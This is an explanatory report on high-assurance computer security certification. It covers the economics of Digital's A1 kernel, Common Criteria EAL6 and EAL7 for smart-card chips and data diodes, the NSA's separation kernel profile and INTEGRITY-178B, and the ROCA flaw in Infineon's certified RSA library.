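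As a rough estimate, if 40 people worked on the kernel for only the last three years, they put in 120 person-years. If the kernel had sold 30 copies, slightly more than the original SCOMP, Digital would have had to recover four person-years of work from each sale, before paying for support, the rest of the evaluation or any new hardware. The true figures could easily be double or half of these, but they would have to be very different to make 30 sales profitable. According to one insider, Digital had plans to fix the kernel's shortcomings but could not convince itself that "the market would ever repay us".

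The A1 requirements had their clearest effect on exports. Aiming for A1 brought the kernel directly under State Department export controls, which Digital expected to interfere with many sales. Those controls came from government policy on highly rated products and were not a technical consequence of proving a design. An equally good kernel with no rating might have been easier to sell abroad, though harder to sell to the Pentagon.

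The A1 requirements were only partly responsible for the missing Ethernet support and the old hardware. Anything added to the trusted computing base had to go through specification, testing and covert channel analysis, so adding a late feature took a lot of work. But Digital's immediate reason for omitting Ethernet was the schedule, and the dependence on particular VAX models came from the virtual machine design. Digital chose that design because the A1 market was small and the design saved it from maintaining an emulator.

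The kernel was built for a large computer that many people used at once, but by 1990 customers were increasingly giving each person a separate machine. This move to workstations had nothing to do with assurance, but it removed some of the need to keep users with different clearances apart on shared hardware. A faster project would have faced the same trend, but it would have had a few years to make sales first.

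Digital would have saved money by dropping the design proof and settling for B3, as Honeywell did with its next version of SCOMP, but that would not have removed the export controls, added Ethernet or brought back the demand for shared machines. IBM's experience also suggests that proof was not the main obstacle. In the mid-1980s, IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system for B2, a class that required no design proof. Lipner reports that IBM then gave the system to Trusted Information Systems, a security consultancy, instead of continuing to market it. The National Academies found that vendors more widely saw secure systems as a significant risk because they cost a lot to develop and seemed to have a small market.

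A government contract could take that risk away from the vendor. The NSA funded LOCK, a project that aimed to meet or exceed the A1 requirements, so its developers were paid as they worked, whereas Digital had to guess how many customers would buy its finished kernel. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes how LOCK changed over seven years from a research project into the development of a specific product, the Standard Mail Guard, which controlled email between networks with different classifications. The contract also required the developers to keep detailed records of their time.

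## Common Criteria EAL6 and EAL7 for chips and data diodes

The Orange Book required an A1 system to have logins, audit records and Bell–LaPadula controls as well as a design proof, so a device with no users to log in would have received a D rating even if its makers had proved it correct. Under the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, developers pick security functions from one catalogue and assurance requirements from another, and only the assurance requirements determine the level. A device that does one simple thing can therefore reach EAL7, while a large operating system with many more security features may reach only EAL4.

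Most products certified at EAL6 are smart card chips. The few certified at EAL7 include data diodes, which let data pass between two networks in only one direction.

### What EAL5, EAL6 and EAL7 require

From EAL5 upwards, developers describe their product in semi-formal notation, such as diagrams or tables whose symbols have fixed meanings. This exposes gaps that ordinary prose can hide, but it is not precise enough for proof. Part 5 of the Common Criteria divides the work among the top three levels as follows:

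| | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security model | None required | Formal, for selected policies | Formal, for selected policies |
| Functional specification | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal version |
| Design | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, in more detail | Semi-formal, plus a formal high-level design |
| Evaluators' check of the developer's tests | A sample | A sample | All of them |
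| Attackers the product must resist | Moderate ability | High ability | High ability |

EAL6 is the lowest level that requires proof. The developer must prove that the security model can never reach an insecure state, but need not prove that the functional specification matches the model, because the specification is only semi-formal. At EAL7 the developer must also write a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and prove that they agree with each other and with the model. EAL7 therefore requires slightly more proof than A1 did, while EAL6 requires less, because an A1 developer had to prove things about a formal specification of the whole interface.

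Neither EAL6 nor EAL7 requires a proof of the code. Developers must map all of the security code to the design, but people check that mapping by reading it.

The word "selected" in the table matters because a proof of one property can leave other attacks uncovered. A chip maker could, for example, model the switch from test mode, in which factory equipment can read the chip's whole memory, to user mode, in which nothing outside the chip can. The model would have two modes and a list of commands, and the proof would show that no sequence of commands leads from user mode back to test mode. The theorem would be useful because an attacker who reached test mode could read the whole memory. But it wouldn't cover a laser pulse that physically forces the chip back into test mode. It also wouldn't cover the encryption code, where researchers have found several of the flaws in highly certified chips.

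The formal model is only one of the ten requirements that differ between EAL5 and EAL6. The others include simpler internal structure, tighter security at the developer's sites, more rigorous testing and a search for vulnerabilities that assumes a more capable attacker. Only five requirements change between EAL6 and EAL7. Two of them involve formal methods, and the search for vulnerabilities stays the same.

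Developers can add individual requirements from a higher level without meeting the rest, and then put a plus sign after their level. An EAL4+ product may have added only a procedure for fixing reported flaws, or it may have added AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability search required at EAL7.

### How many products reached EAL6 and EAL7

The Spanish testing laboratory jtsec counts certificates by collecting them from the international Common Criteria website and the national certification bodies. The table combines jtsec's *2019 Common Criteria Statistics Report* and *CC Statistics 2024*.

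| Level | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 78 | 48 |
| EAL4 | 73 | 61 |
| EAL5 | 51 | 75 |
| EAL6 | 27 | 49 |
| EAL7 | 0 | 1 |
| Protection profile with no EAL | 135 | 148 |
| All certificates | 368 | 382 |

The number of EAL6 certificates nearly doubled while the total barely changed, so their share rose from about 7 to 13 percent. Small differences in the table mean little, because a product with two kinds of certificate can appear twice and the 2019 rows add up to four fewer than the total. These discrepancies are too small to explain the growth in EAL6 certificates.

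EAL7 certificates have stayed rare. jtsec's *CC Cert Stats 2018* records one in 2018 and none in 2017. EAL7 made up 0.11 percent of certificates from 2015 to 2019, which works out to two, and six more followed in the next five years. Eight in ten years is a faster rate than A1's four in fifteen, but EAL7 accounts for a much smaller share of its regime, since certification bodies issued roughly 3,800 certificates in that decade, compared with 76 Orange Book evaluations in total.

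The certificates that required proof also came from few countries. Germany and the Netherlands each issued 17 of the 49 EAL6 certificates in 2024, and France issued the other 15. The Netherlands also issued the only EAL7 certificate. The United States issued 73 certificates that year, all against protection profiles with no assurance level. jtsec had to leave out three certificates that the Dutch body lists as "withheld", so these figures may omit a few sensitive products.

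Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), the official international list as of June that year, includes EAL6+ chips from Samsung, STMicroelectronics and NXP. One of NXP's entries, JCOP 4, includes an operating system for running card applications, so EAL6 is not limited to bare hardware. General-purpose software has much lower ratings. Fortinet's firewall operating system had EAL4+, for example, and Oracle's main database had EAL2. The best-known exception is INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel (a small operating system core that isolates programs from one another), which reached EAL6+ under a profile written by the NSA.

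### A data diode at EAL7

A data diode connects a network that holds secrets (the high side) to one that does not (the low side). Suppose the airlift planner from the Orange Book example now works on a classified network and needs weather reports from an unclassified one. The reports have to get in without letting anything out. In a typical diode, a light source on the low side sends light through an optical fibre to a detector on the high side. The diode cannot carry a signal back because the high side has no light source and the low side has no detector.

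The property to prove is that no information flows from the high side to the low side. One way to state this precisely is to compare two runs of the device. The low side sends the same data in both runs, but the high side behaves differently, perhaps sending nothing in one and trying every available way to leak data in the other. If the low side observes the same thing in both runs, whatever the high side does, then no information about the high side has reached it.

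A simplified version of the proof splits the device's state into a sender part and a receiver part, and goes step by step:

- At the start, the sender is in the same state in both runs.
- When the low side hands over data, the new state of the sender depends only on its old state and on that data, which are the same in both runs.
- When the sender emits light, only the receiver changes.
- When the high side collects data or does anything else, again only the receiver changes.

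So the sender is in the same state in both runs after any number of steps. An observer on the low side can see only the sender, and therefore sees the same thing each time. The argument depends entirely on the design having no operation that copies anything from the receiver to the sender. A real evaluation covers more detail than this, but a diode is still a realistic candidate for EAL7. VMS was not, because the proof for a time-sharing computer has to deal with files, disks, clocks and hundreds of operations, any of which might carry information the wrong way.

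The proof also depends on physical facts that someone has to establish, namely that the detector does not emit light and that no signal leaks back through a shared power supply. The Danish company Arbit, which makes one of the two EAL7+ diodes on the June 2024 list, advertises "galvanic" separation between the networks, meaning that no electric current can pass between them, and claims that its diode has no covert channels. Engineers can test such claims and inspect the circuits, but a theorem about senders and receivers assumes that the claims are true.

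Arbit says its certificate covers the evaluated hardware platform. A working installation also needs software, because most network programs rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, which a diode cannot carry. Customers therefore put a computer on each side of the diode. The one on the sending side acknowledges the data on the receiver's behalf and sends it across with enough redundancy to survive some losses. If an attacker takes over either computer, the hardware still prevents secrets from leaving, which is a good reason to limit the certificate to the hardware. But data can go missing without the sender finding out, and an incoming file, such as a weather report, can carry malicious software into the classified network. The diode also offers no protection if somebody installs it backwards or connects the two networks with another cable.

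Most competing diodes have no such proof. The June 2024 list includes at least ten EAL4+ certificates for one-way devices, most of which added AVA_VAN.5, the same level of vulnerability analysis that EAL7 requires. The other EAL7+ diode, from the Dutch company Fox-IT, appears on the list twice. Singapore certified it at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 in 2020, and the Netherlands certified what seems to be the same model at EAL7+ in 2023. The second certification added a formal model, formal descriptions of the design and complete retesting, but the assumed attacker was no stronger.

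Fox-IT evidently expected some customers to care about the difference. So did Arbit, whose first EAL7+ certificate ran from April 2021 to April 2026 and which has since completed a full recertification, presumably because it found that the label helps sales. Still, about a dozen certificates at lower levels suggest that many diode buyers are satisfied with less assurance, perhaps because they find the one-way fibre convincing enough without a formal proof.

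### Why chip makers pay

Chip makers obtained dozens of certificates in 2024 at a level that requires proof, whereas Digital could not find enough buyers for one proved kernel. One reason is that chip makers' customers often cannot buy an uncertified chip. European law requires a security certificate for tachograph cards, which record lorry drivers' hours, and for devices that create the most trusted kind of electronic signature. Governments usually ask for certified chips in passports. jtsec counted 80 products in 2024 that followed the standard protection profile for security chips, up from 43 in 2019, and 19 that followed a profile for passports.

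These mandates explain why chip makers seek certificates, but not why they go as far as EAL6. The security chip profile requires only EAL4 with extra site security and AVA_VAN.5. Spain's electronic passport and residence permit, both certified in spring 2024, have EAL4+, which does not include a formal model.

Chip makers can afford this because they sell so many chips. Suppose, hypothetically, that everything needed for an EAL6 certificate costs $3 million. That adds 3 cents to the cost of each chip if the maker sells 100 million, and only 9 cents if the certificate costs three times as much. Spread over 30 computers, roughly SCOMP's sales, $3 million would add $100,000 to each.

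One evaluation can also serve several products. A Samsung certificate of May 2024 covers seven related chips. Other companies add an operating system to a certified chip, and then an application such as a passport or a signature card, with each new evaluation relying on the results of the one below. The Common Criteria have a package of requirements for such composite products. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* describes an ecosystem of entangled products, though it also notes that researchers had hardly explored how far they depend on one another. A chip certified at a high level suits almost any customer's plans, which is probably one reason why makers aim above the minimum. NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics and Infineon obtained 111 certificates between them in 2024, and competition may be another reason, since none of them would want its chips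 to have the lowest level.

A chip also suits this kind of certification because its circuits do not change after it leaves the factory. Operating system vendors constantly issue corrections, which the certificate does not cover. A product's size and history also matter. The Common Criteria describe EAL4 as the highest level at which it is likely to be economical to adapt an existing product line, so a vendor with an established operating system would have to redesign it to go higher. Microsoft obtained EAL4+ for one version of its SQL Server 2022 database in September 2023, then the lower EAL2+ for a later version in May 2024.

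None of this shows that chip buyers value the proof itself. An NXP microcontroller for cars, recertified in France in April 2024, comes close to testing whether they do. It is certified at EAL5+, with additions that include eight of the ten requirements separating EAL5 from EAL6. It lacks the formal security model and a more rigorous analysis of test coverage. NXP can write formal models, since it has other products at EAL6+. It seems to have decided that this chip's customers would pay for nearly everything in EAL6 except the proof. Honeywell had reached a similar conclusion about A1 and B3. But the steady growth of EAL6 suggests that the proof is no longer much of an obstacle. A maker that has modelled one generation of chips can presumably reuse most of the model for the next.

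### What an evaluation costs

Companies rarely publish what they spent on an EAL6 or EAL7 certificate. The US Government Accountability Office collected costs and timetables in 2006, but only for EAL2 to EAL4, which do not require a formal model. Those figures are dated and a poor guide to what formal proof costs.

The Common Criteria describe the expected burden in words. EAL2 should not require substantially more money or time than good commercial practice. At EAL5 the extra cost is probably "not large" for a company that already develops its products rigorously and plans for the level from the start. EAL6 is for "premium" products that protect assets valuable enough to justify the additional cost, and EAL7 is for extremely high risks or very valuable assets. These are the standard's own descriptions, and they do not separate the cost of proof from the cost of a level's other requirements.

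The supply of evaluators is also limited. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* (2026) covers more than 238 evaluations that the company has completed under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes since 2002, none of them above EAL5+. Evidently, a large and experienced laboratory can do well without ever checking a formal security model.

### Recognition abroad

A company that earns a high level in one country may get little credit for it in another. Under the international recognition arrangement, governments accept each other's certificates up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for products that follow a protection profile developed jointly by several countries. Any other certificate at EAL3 or above counts as EAL2. The United States therefore recognizes the German EAL7+ certificate for Arbit's diode only as equivalent to EAL2. American buyers can still read the German evaluation themselves, but their government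 has not agreed to rely on it beyond EAL2.

Under an older agreement known as SOG-IS, European governments went further and recognized one another's certificates up to EAL4 in general, and at higher levels for smart cards and a few similar kinds of hardware. A German passport office could therefore accept a French EAL6 certificate for a passport chip, which helps explain why the EAL6 certificates of 2024 all came from three European countries.

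The EU has now replaced its national schemes with a single one, EUCC, which also uses the Common Criteria. Thales' *Introducing EUCC* gives its launch date as 27 February 2025, and one of the first two certificates went to a Thales tachograph card. According to atsec, the old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. These include the German, French and Dutch schemes that issued all the EAL6 certificates of 2024. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)* describes the new scheme as voluntary.

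EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities. The EUCC regulation assigns "substantial" to products evaluated at AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and "high" to those at levels 3, 4 and 5. Developers can still claim EAL6 or EAL7 within the scheme, which still require a formal model, but the legal label does not depend on one. EAL4 already includes AVA_VAN level 3, so an ordinary firewall with the evidence for EAL4 would qualify as "high", the same label as a data diode with a proved design.

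## The NSA's separation kernel profile and its withdrawal in 2011

The Orange Book set requirements for complete secure operating systems. Under the Common Criteria, the NSA could set them for something smaller, and in 2003 it started work on a protection profile for separation kernels. It issued the final version in June 2007 and withdrew it in 2011. Only one operating system, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, seems to have been certified under the profile.

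### Why a smaller kernel looked promising

The computer scientist John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology (2022), he wanted to move the separation of programs out of the operating system and into a kernel small enough to understand fully and prove correct.

A separation kernel divides a computer's memory, processor time and devices among partitions, each of which runs its own programs as if it had a machine to itself. As Nguyen, Levin and Irvine describe in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*, the kernel guarantees that a program in one partition cannot detect what a program in another is doing, or receive anything from it, unless the kernel has set up an explicit route between them.

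Take an invented example, a military radio with three partitions. The first holds secret messages, the second encrypts them, and the third sends the results over an unclassified network. The kernel allows data to pass from the first partition to the second and from the second to the third, and nowhere else. Suppose the developers prove two things about every kernel operation:

- An operation performed for one partition changes only that partition and the ones it may send to.
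- What changes depends only on data in the sending and receiving partitions.

Then only the second and third partitions can affect what the third one holds, and in doing so they can use only the secret messages that the second has already received. A message can reach the network only through the encryption partition, however many operations the kernel performs. The proof does not show that the encryption works, but it means that a bug in the rest of the radio cannot bypass the encryption, so reviewers can concentrate on one fairly small program.

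A separation kernel inside a radio or a cockpit display has no users to log in, whereas Digital's VAX kernel had to imitate a whole computer for users who logged in and shared disks. The separation kernel also reads its rules from a configuration file, so customers with quite different policies can use the same evaluated kernel.

There was also demand for such a product. NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, from January 2009, describes "significant interest" from developers of embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). They wanted to handle several levels of classified data on one processor, which would save space, weight and power. An aircraft maker benefits from replacing three computers with one even if it doesn't care about formal proof, whereas A1 had offered buyers little besides assurance.

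One small kernel had already shown that proof was feasible. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a Rockwell Collins processor, the AAMP7G, with a separation kernel in its microcode. The NSA had certified it based partly on a formal proof, without using the new profile.

### The information flow rules

The NSA had a small team from MITRE and the Naval Postgraduate School write the profile. According to Levin, Nguyen and colleagues in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, the work took four years, partly because nobody had written a US government profile for such a high level of assurance before.

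Their original policy had two sets of rules, one for partitions and one for individual programs. A program could read or write a resource, such as a block of memory, only if both of these conditions held:

- The partition rules let the program's partition read or write the resource's partition.
- The program rules let that particular program read or write that particular resource.

The program rules apply the principle of least privilege, that a program should have no more access than its job requires. An attacker who takes over one program in a partition does not gain the privileges of the others. The partition rules are short enough for a security officer to check, however long the list of program rules becomes.

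This policy was stable for two years. In 2006 the team loosened it so that vendors could use either set of rules without the other. The NSA then asked for program rules with three settings: allow, deny and "don't care". In the final version, a program rule left blank counts as "don't care", so the partition rule decides.

Suppose the radio's encryption partition also contains a logging program that handles unencrypted messages, and the person configuring the radio forgets to write any rules for it. Under the original policy, the kernel would stop this program from writing to the network partition, but under the final policy it would allow the write because the program's partition has permission. The radio could therefore leak unencrypted messages even if a developer had proved that the kernel enforces the final policy.

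Levin and colleagues consider the final policy more complicated and less restrictive than their original policy, and suggest that vendors use the original as the default. They also point out that the profile's covert channel requirements are meaningless without the partition rules, which a customer may switch off.

The Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the NSA responsible for defending government systems, acknowledged this dependence on configuration in its *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). It left system designers to judge whether a given configuration suited its purpose, and warned that a conforming kernel was not enough by itself to protect national security information in a larger system. Moving the policy into a file kept the kernel small, but it also moved some of the most likely mistakes outside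 the evaluation.

### Hardware, and evidence beyond EAL6

"High robustness" was the US government's term for the strongest protection combined with the strongest assurance. Levin and colleagues explain that even a product that met every EAL7 requirement would not qualify if its evaluation left out the hardware.

This was awkward because chip makers rarely share their designs. In 2006 Nguyen and colleagues still had no agreed solution. They also worried that an enemy might tamper with a component. They noted that a developer could counter this by never upgrading the hardware after the first design, but that this would be prohibitively expensive. The final profile had five requirements for the hardware platform: it had to be defined, specified, tested for conformance, tested for security and assessed for vulnerabilities. A developer can do much of this without the chip maker's designs, but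 the results are weaker evidence than a proof about the circuits would be.

For the software, the team started from EAL6 and added requirements from EAL7, including one for testing down to the level of the source code. The team then wrote requirements for what the Common Criteria did not cover well, such as the tools that prepare the configuration file, the process that starts the kernel in a secure state, and a plan for maintaining the rating after changes. Of the 36 assurance requirements in the final evaluations, 19 were new or modified. Evaluators had no standard method for checking many of these and had to develop their own.

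### INTEGRITY-178B and its two certificates

INTEGRITY-178B is a real-time operating system used mainly in aircraft. According to its maker, Green Hills Software, it had been certified for safety at Level A since 2002, so the company already had an unusual amount of documentation and test evidence. Green Hills Software (2005) reported that its evaluator, a laboratory belonging to the contractor SAIC, began by looking at this material. Digital had no such material to start from, and no second group of customers paying for much of the same work.

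| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | Green Hills selects SAIC and the evaluation begins |
| August–October 2006 | The profile's authors revise its policy |
| June 2007 | The NSA issues version 1.03 of the profile |
| April 2008 | SAIC finishes its evaluation |
| August 2008 | The NSA finishes its own tests |
| September 2008 | First certificate |
| July 2009 | Extension to the F-35's cockpit display |
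| January 2011 | Second certificate, for a later version |

The first certificate took nearly three and a half years. For more than two of those years, Green Hills was working towards a profile that was still a draft and whose central policy changed. Part of the delay therefore came from being first, and the second evaluation could reuse methods developed for the first.

The certificates describe the product as EAL6+, although SAIC, which evaluated it, concluded that the kernel "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level" because so many of the requirements were not standard ones. NIAP, the US certification body managed by the NSA, records this conclusion in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008). Its *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

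Levin and colleagues had deliberately made no EAL claim for their profile, and they asked NIAP about the first certificate. NIAP's answer implied that the product's security target "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". This did not satisfy Levin and colleagues, because nobody had published rules for translating custom requirements into a level. The evaluation was demanding and in some respects went further than EAL6, but "EAL6+" was a rough translation that hid the evaluation's distinctive features.

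### What the evaluators proved and tested

The requirements included a formal model of the security policy and formal arguments connecting the kernel's descriptions at different levels of detail. Green Hills Software (2008) described these as mathematical proof of the policies, formal specifications, and "formal correspondence between design and implementation". This suggests that the formal work came closer to the code than an A1 design proof had to. But the public validation reports do not include the model or its theorems, and the detailed evaluation report is proprietary, so outsiders have to trust NIAP and SAIC on how much of the code the proof covered.

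The reports give more detail about testing. Green Hills had automated its tests and instrumented them to confirm that they exercised every instruction and both outcomes of every decision. SAIC reran the whole suite and examined the tests' source code, but wrote few tests of its own. Most of those checked that the configuration tools worked and did not lead people into mistakes.

An NSA team then installed the kernel and tried to break into it, using the same kinds of tools as the laboratory and some that the agency had built. The NSA had access to the source code, according to Green Hills. In both evaluations the team judged that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker. This is stronger evidence than most commercial products have, although NIAP published neither the attacks nor any flaws that Green Hills had to fix before the kernel passed.

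Both certificates cover the kernel on one circuit board, a Compact PCI card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. They don't cover device drivers, which customers have to supply. Green Hills Software (2011) announced that the second certified version supported networking and a file system, but the evaluated kernel contains no file system. Such features run in partitions on top of it.

In 2008 NIAP stated that the card had no security dependency on other devices connected to the same bus. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) warns that customers using the same model of card may have to trust some of those devices. NIAP attributes this to how the bus hardware works. The 2008 evaluation had apparently missed or understated a limitation, and a formal model of the software could not have exposed it if the model took the hardware's behaviour for granted.

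In the second report, NIAP also warned that turning on the card's level 2 cache, a store of recently used data, could have "serious implications" for security. Customers might want the cache on for performance, but the evaluators had tested the card with it off, because partitions that share a cache can use it as a covert channel. The kernel could reduce the rate of its remaining covert channels to any desired level, with some loss of performance. A customer who needed exact figures had to obtain further analysis from Green Hills.

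### Keeping the certificate up to date

In July 2009 Green Hills asked to extend the first certificate to a version for the F-35 fighter's cockpit display, which ran on a different board with a newer processor. CCEVS, the evaluation scheme that NIAP runs, approved the extension after 22 days. The *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2009) records that CCEVS accepted the changes as minor because they did not affect the flow of information between partitions.

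So maintenance could be quick. But the decision relied on the developer's own analysis of the changes, and CCEVS recorded no new penetration tests. A certificate that had depended on the details of one board now covered another on much less evidence. The alternative was a new evaluation. In both full evaluations, the NSA finished its tests about four months after SAIC, even though it could study the card without time pressure. Makers of ordinary PCs change processors, firmware and graphics hardware far more often than makers of cockpit displays.

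### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

In a brief public notice, the NSA explained the withdrawal by saying that supporting evaluations under the profile had revealed difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity "when applied to complex commodity platforms". It referred vendors to an email, a set of questions and answers, and a paper called "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations". The paper dates from March 2010, so the agency had put its doubts in writing ten months before it issued the second certificate.

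The title of that paper and the wording of the notice both point to ordinary PCs rather than aircraft. In its 2008 announcement, Green Hills had promoted the technology for government laptops, desktops and servers running Windows or Linux in virtual machines, and had promised control systems "that cannot be hacked". The certified product was a kernel on a single embedded card with part of its cache turned off. A workstation has more devices, more shared hardware and more firmware, all of which could undermine separation, and their makers might not disclose how they work.

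Government users were unlikely to give up their PCs for something easier to evaluate. *NetTop 8 Years Later* reports that in the 1990s even the national security community could not resist cheap Windows workstations, despite repeated security warnings.

Neither the NSA nor Green Hills seems to have published the cost of an evaluation. The kernel was only part of the expense. Galois' *Separation Kernel* calls both the cost per unit and the cost of developing applications for separation kernels "prohibitive". Galois, a research company, had some reason to stress these costs because it had government funding to reduce them, but its complaint is consistent with the NSA's.

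According to Aviation Today, the NSA still called separation kernels and least privilege "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and advised developers to keep consulting the profile. But it would no longer support certifying operating systems in general, and would instead look at the assurance argument for a complete system in its context. This follows from the warning in the profile that a conforming kernel was not sufficient. In its 2009 guidance, the agency had already described four ways of using evaluated kernels in embedded systems, and advised redesigning the fourth because no reasonable guidance could make it safe enough.

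The withdrawal was part of a broader American move from assurance levels to approved profiles, under which operating systems can still be certified. The US *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* covers the kernel, its drivers, shared libraries and some of the bundled applications. This is far more software than a separation kernel contains, and it is a poor candidate for complete formal analysis.

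### The dispute over old certificates

In 2020 two competing vendors argued in Aviation Today about whether the old certificates were still meaningful. Markus Jastroch, a spokesman for the German company SYSGO, which sells a rival kernel called PikeOS, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had maintained them in the nine years since the withdrawal. Any vulnerabilities discovered in that time would therefore remain in the certified versions. Jastroch said SYSGO continually renewed its own certificates with the German authorities.

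Richard Jaenicke, director of marketing for safety and security products at Green Hills, conceded that the point about uncorrected versions was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. He said Green Hills used the certified code as a starting point and gave customers who needed the highest assurance up-to-date evidence at the same level. He added that the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178 or its newer multicore version.

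The public record supports SYSGO, at least on the first certificate. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* lists that certificate as archived, valid until July 2012, with the F-35 extension as its only update. Green Hills may have had little choice. Corsec's *Common Criteria Updates* explains that NIAP decides whether a product stays eligible for maintenance after its profile is withdrawn.

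Jaenicke's claim about vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. An empty list of vulnerabilities is some evidence of security, especially since aircraft makers have used the software widely. But outside researchers have less opportunity to examine a proprietary kernel in military equipment than a phone or a web browser, and its users have little reason to publish what they find. The claim also covers versions that the NSA never evaluated under the profile. A clean record for those versions would reflect well on Green Hills' engineering, but it would not show how much the formal proof contributed.

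### The certificates as a selling point

Twelve years after the profile's withdrawal, Curtiss-Wright's *COTS Hardware Supporting INTEGRITY 178tuMP* (2023) still advertises the multicore version of INTEGRITY-178 on its circuit boards as the only commercial operating system certified to the NSA's profile. However, the NSA's certificates named an earlier product on another board with a different processor. An engineer may reasonably take the older evaluation as a sign of the developer's competence, but it does not certify the new combination of software and hardware.

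Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178 Customer Success* lists more than 80 "DO-178B/C Level A/EAL 6+" certification packages on over 30 processors. That label combines flight safety with security, so the total does not show how many customers asked for the security evidence. The list does show that the business was in aviation. Customers who already had to satisfy aviation authorities gave Green Hills a reason to keep producing rigorous evidence after the NSA had stopped certifying kernels.

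The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme now protects secret data with commercial products. The NSA requires its clients to register each complete solution, with a compliance checklist and network diagrams. In Europe, developers of separation kernels have tried to revive the idea of a common profile. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* describes how one project wrote a basic profile with additional modules, then asked certification bodies and system integrators whether it would suit them.

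## Security flaws found in highly certified chips

Few outsiders could examine INTEGRITY-178B, but anyone can buy a security chip and attack it. Researchers have twice found serious flaws this way in the cryptographic libraries of Infineon, a large German chip maker. ROCA, published in 2017, let an attacker calculate secret keys from public ones. EUCLEAK, published in 2024, let an attacker with physical access work out secret keys from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

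One Infineon chip, the M7892 B11, had both flaws. Germany's certification body, BSI (2012), certified it at EAL6 plus a procedure for fixing reported flaws. The certificate covered version 1.02.013 of Infineon's libraries for RSA and elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of cryptography. ROCA broke the RSA library and EUCLEAK the elliptic-curve library. Both flaws were therefore inside the target of evaluation, and EAL6 required a formal security model.

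### How ROCA worked

An RSA key starts with two large primes, p and q. The card publishes their product, N, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who can factor N can forge the owner's signatures. In 2017 there was no known practical way to factor a 2048-bit N made from random primes.

The usual way to find a prime is to pick a random number, test it, and try again if it fails. This is slow on a smart card, and Infineon's library took a shortcut, probably to save time. According to Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, every prime it produced had the form

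p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed, known product of the first few dozen or more primes, and only k and a are secret. The formula guarantees that none of these small primes divides p, so fewer candidates fail the test.

The formula can generate very few primes. In a simplified version with M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, the powers of 65537 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210, whereas primes above 7 can leave any of 48. This version could never generate the prime 223, for example, because 223 leaves a remainder of 13, which is not one of the 12. For a real 512-bit key, each prime should contain 256 bits of randomness, but k and a together supply only 99.

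The pattern also shows in the public key. The product of two numbers with remainders among the 12 also has one of those remainders, so N does too. In the toy version, a quarter of ordinary keys would pass a test for this pattern by accident. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2^154, and the test takes microseconds. An attacker could therefore pick out the vulnerable keys in a huge public directory almost immediately.

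To factor a key, Nemec and colleagues adapted a method that Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s. If an attacker knows the remainder of p after division by some number at least half as long as p, the method finds p quickly. The attacker could guess a, calculate the remainder and check whether the method produces a factor, but a 2048-bit key would need up to 2^255 guesses, which is too many to try.

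The researchers got around this by dropping some of M's prime factors. This worked because M was longer than the method needed, and p has the same form with a smaller M. In the toy version, dropping the 7 leaves M = 30 and reduces the number of possible remainders from 12 to 4. For 2048-bit keys, shortening M from 971 bits to 553 cut the number of guesses to about 2^34, each taking a fifth of a second.

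| Key length | Most guesses needed | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2^99 | 3 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 2^55 | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

These figures are worst cases at 2017 prices, and an average attack would take half as long. A thousand cores sharing the work would need at most about 51 days to break a 2048-bit key. Oddly, 3072-bit keys were safer than 4096-bit ones. The library used the same M for 2048-bit and 3072-bit keys, but an attack on a 3072-bit key needed most of M, so an attacker could drop little of it.

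Infineon's method resembled one published by Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier, but Infineon always used 65537 where the published method picks a random number. Nemec and colleagues report that the published method does not have the flaw.

### Estonian identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, run companies and vote online. The cards had 2048-bit keys, and the researchers sampled the public keys from a directory published by Estonia. Of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens, 55 percent had vulnerable keys. So did all 4,414 sampled e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. None of the 30,471 sampled mobile phone identities were affected. Across the population, at least hundreds of thousands of keys were vulnerable.

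France's certification body, ANSSI (2013), had certified the card's platform, that is, the chip and software on which its applications ran. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* gives the level as EAL5 plus tighter security at the developer's sites and a search for vulnerabilities that assumes a highly capable attacker (AVA_VAN.5).

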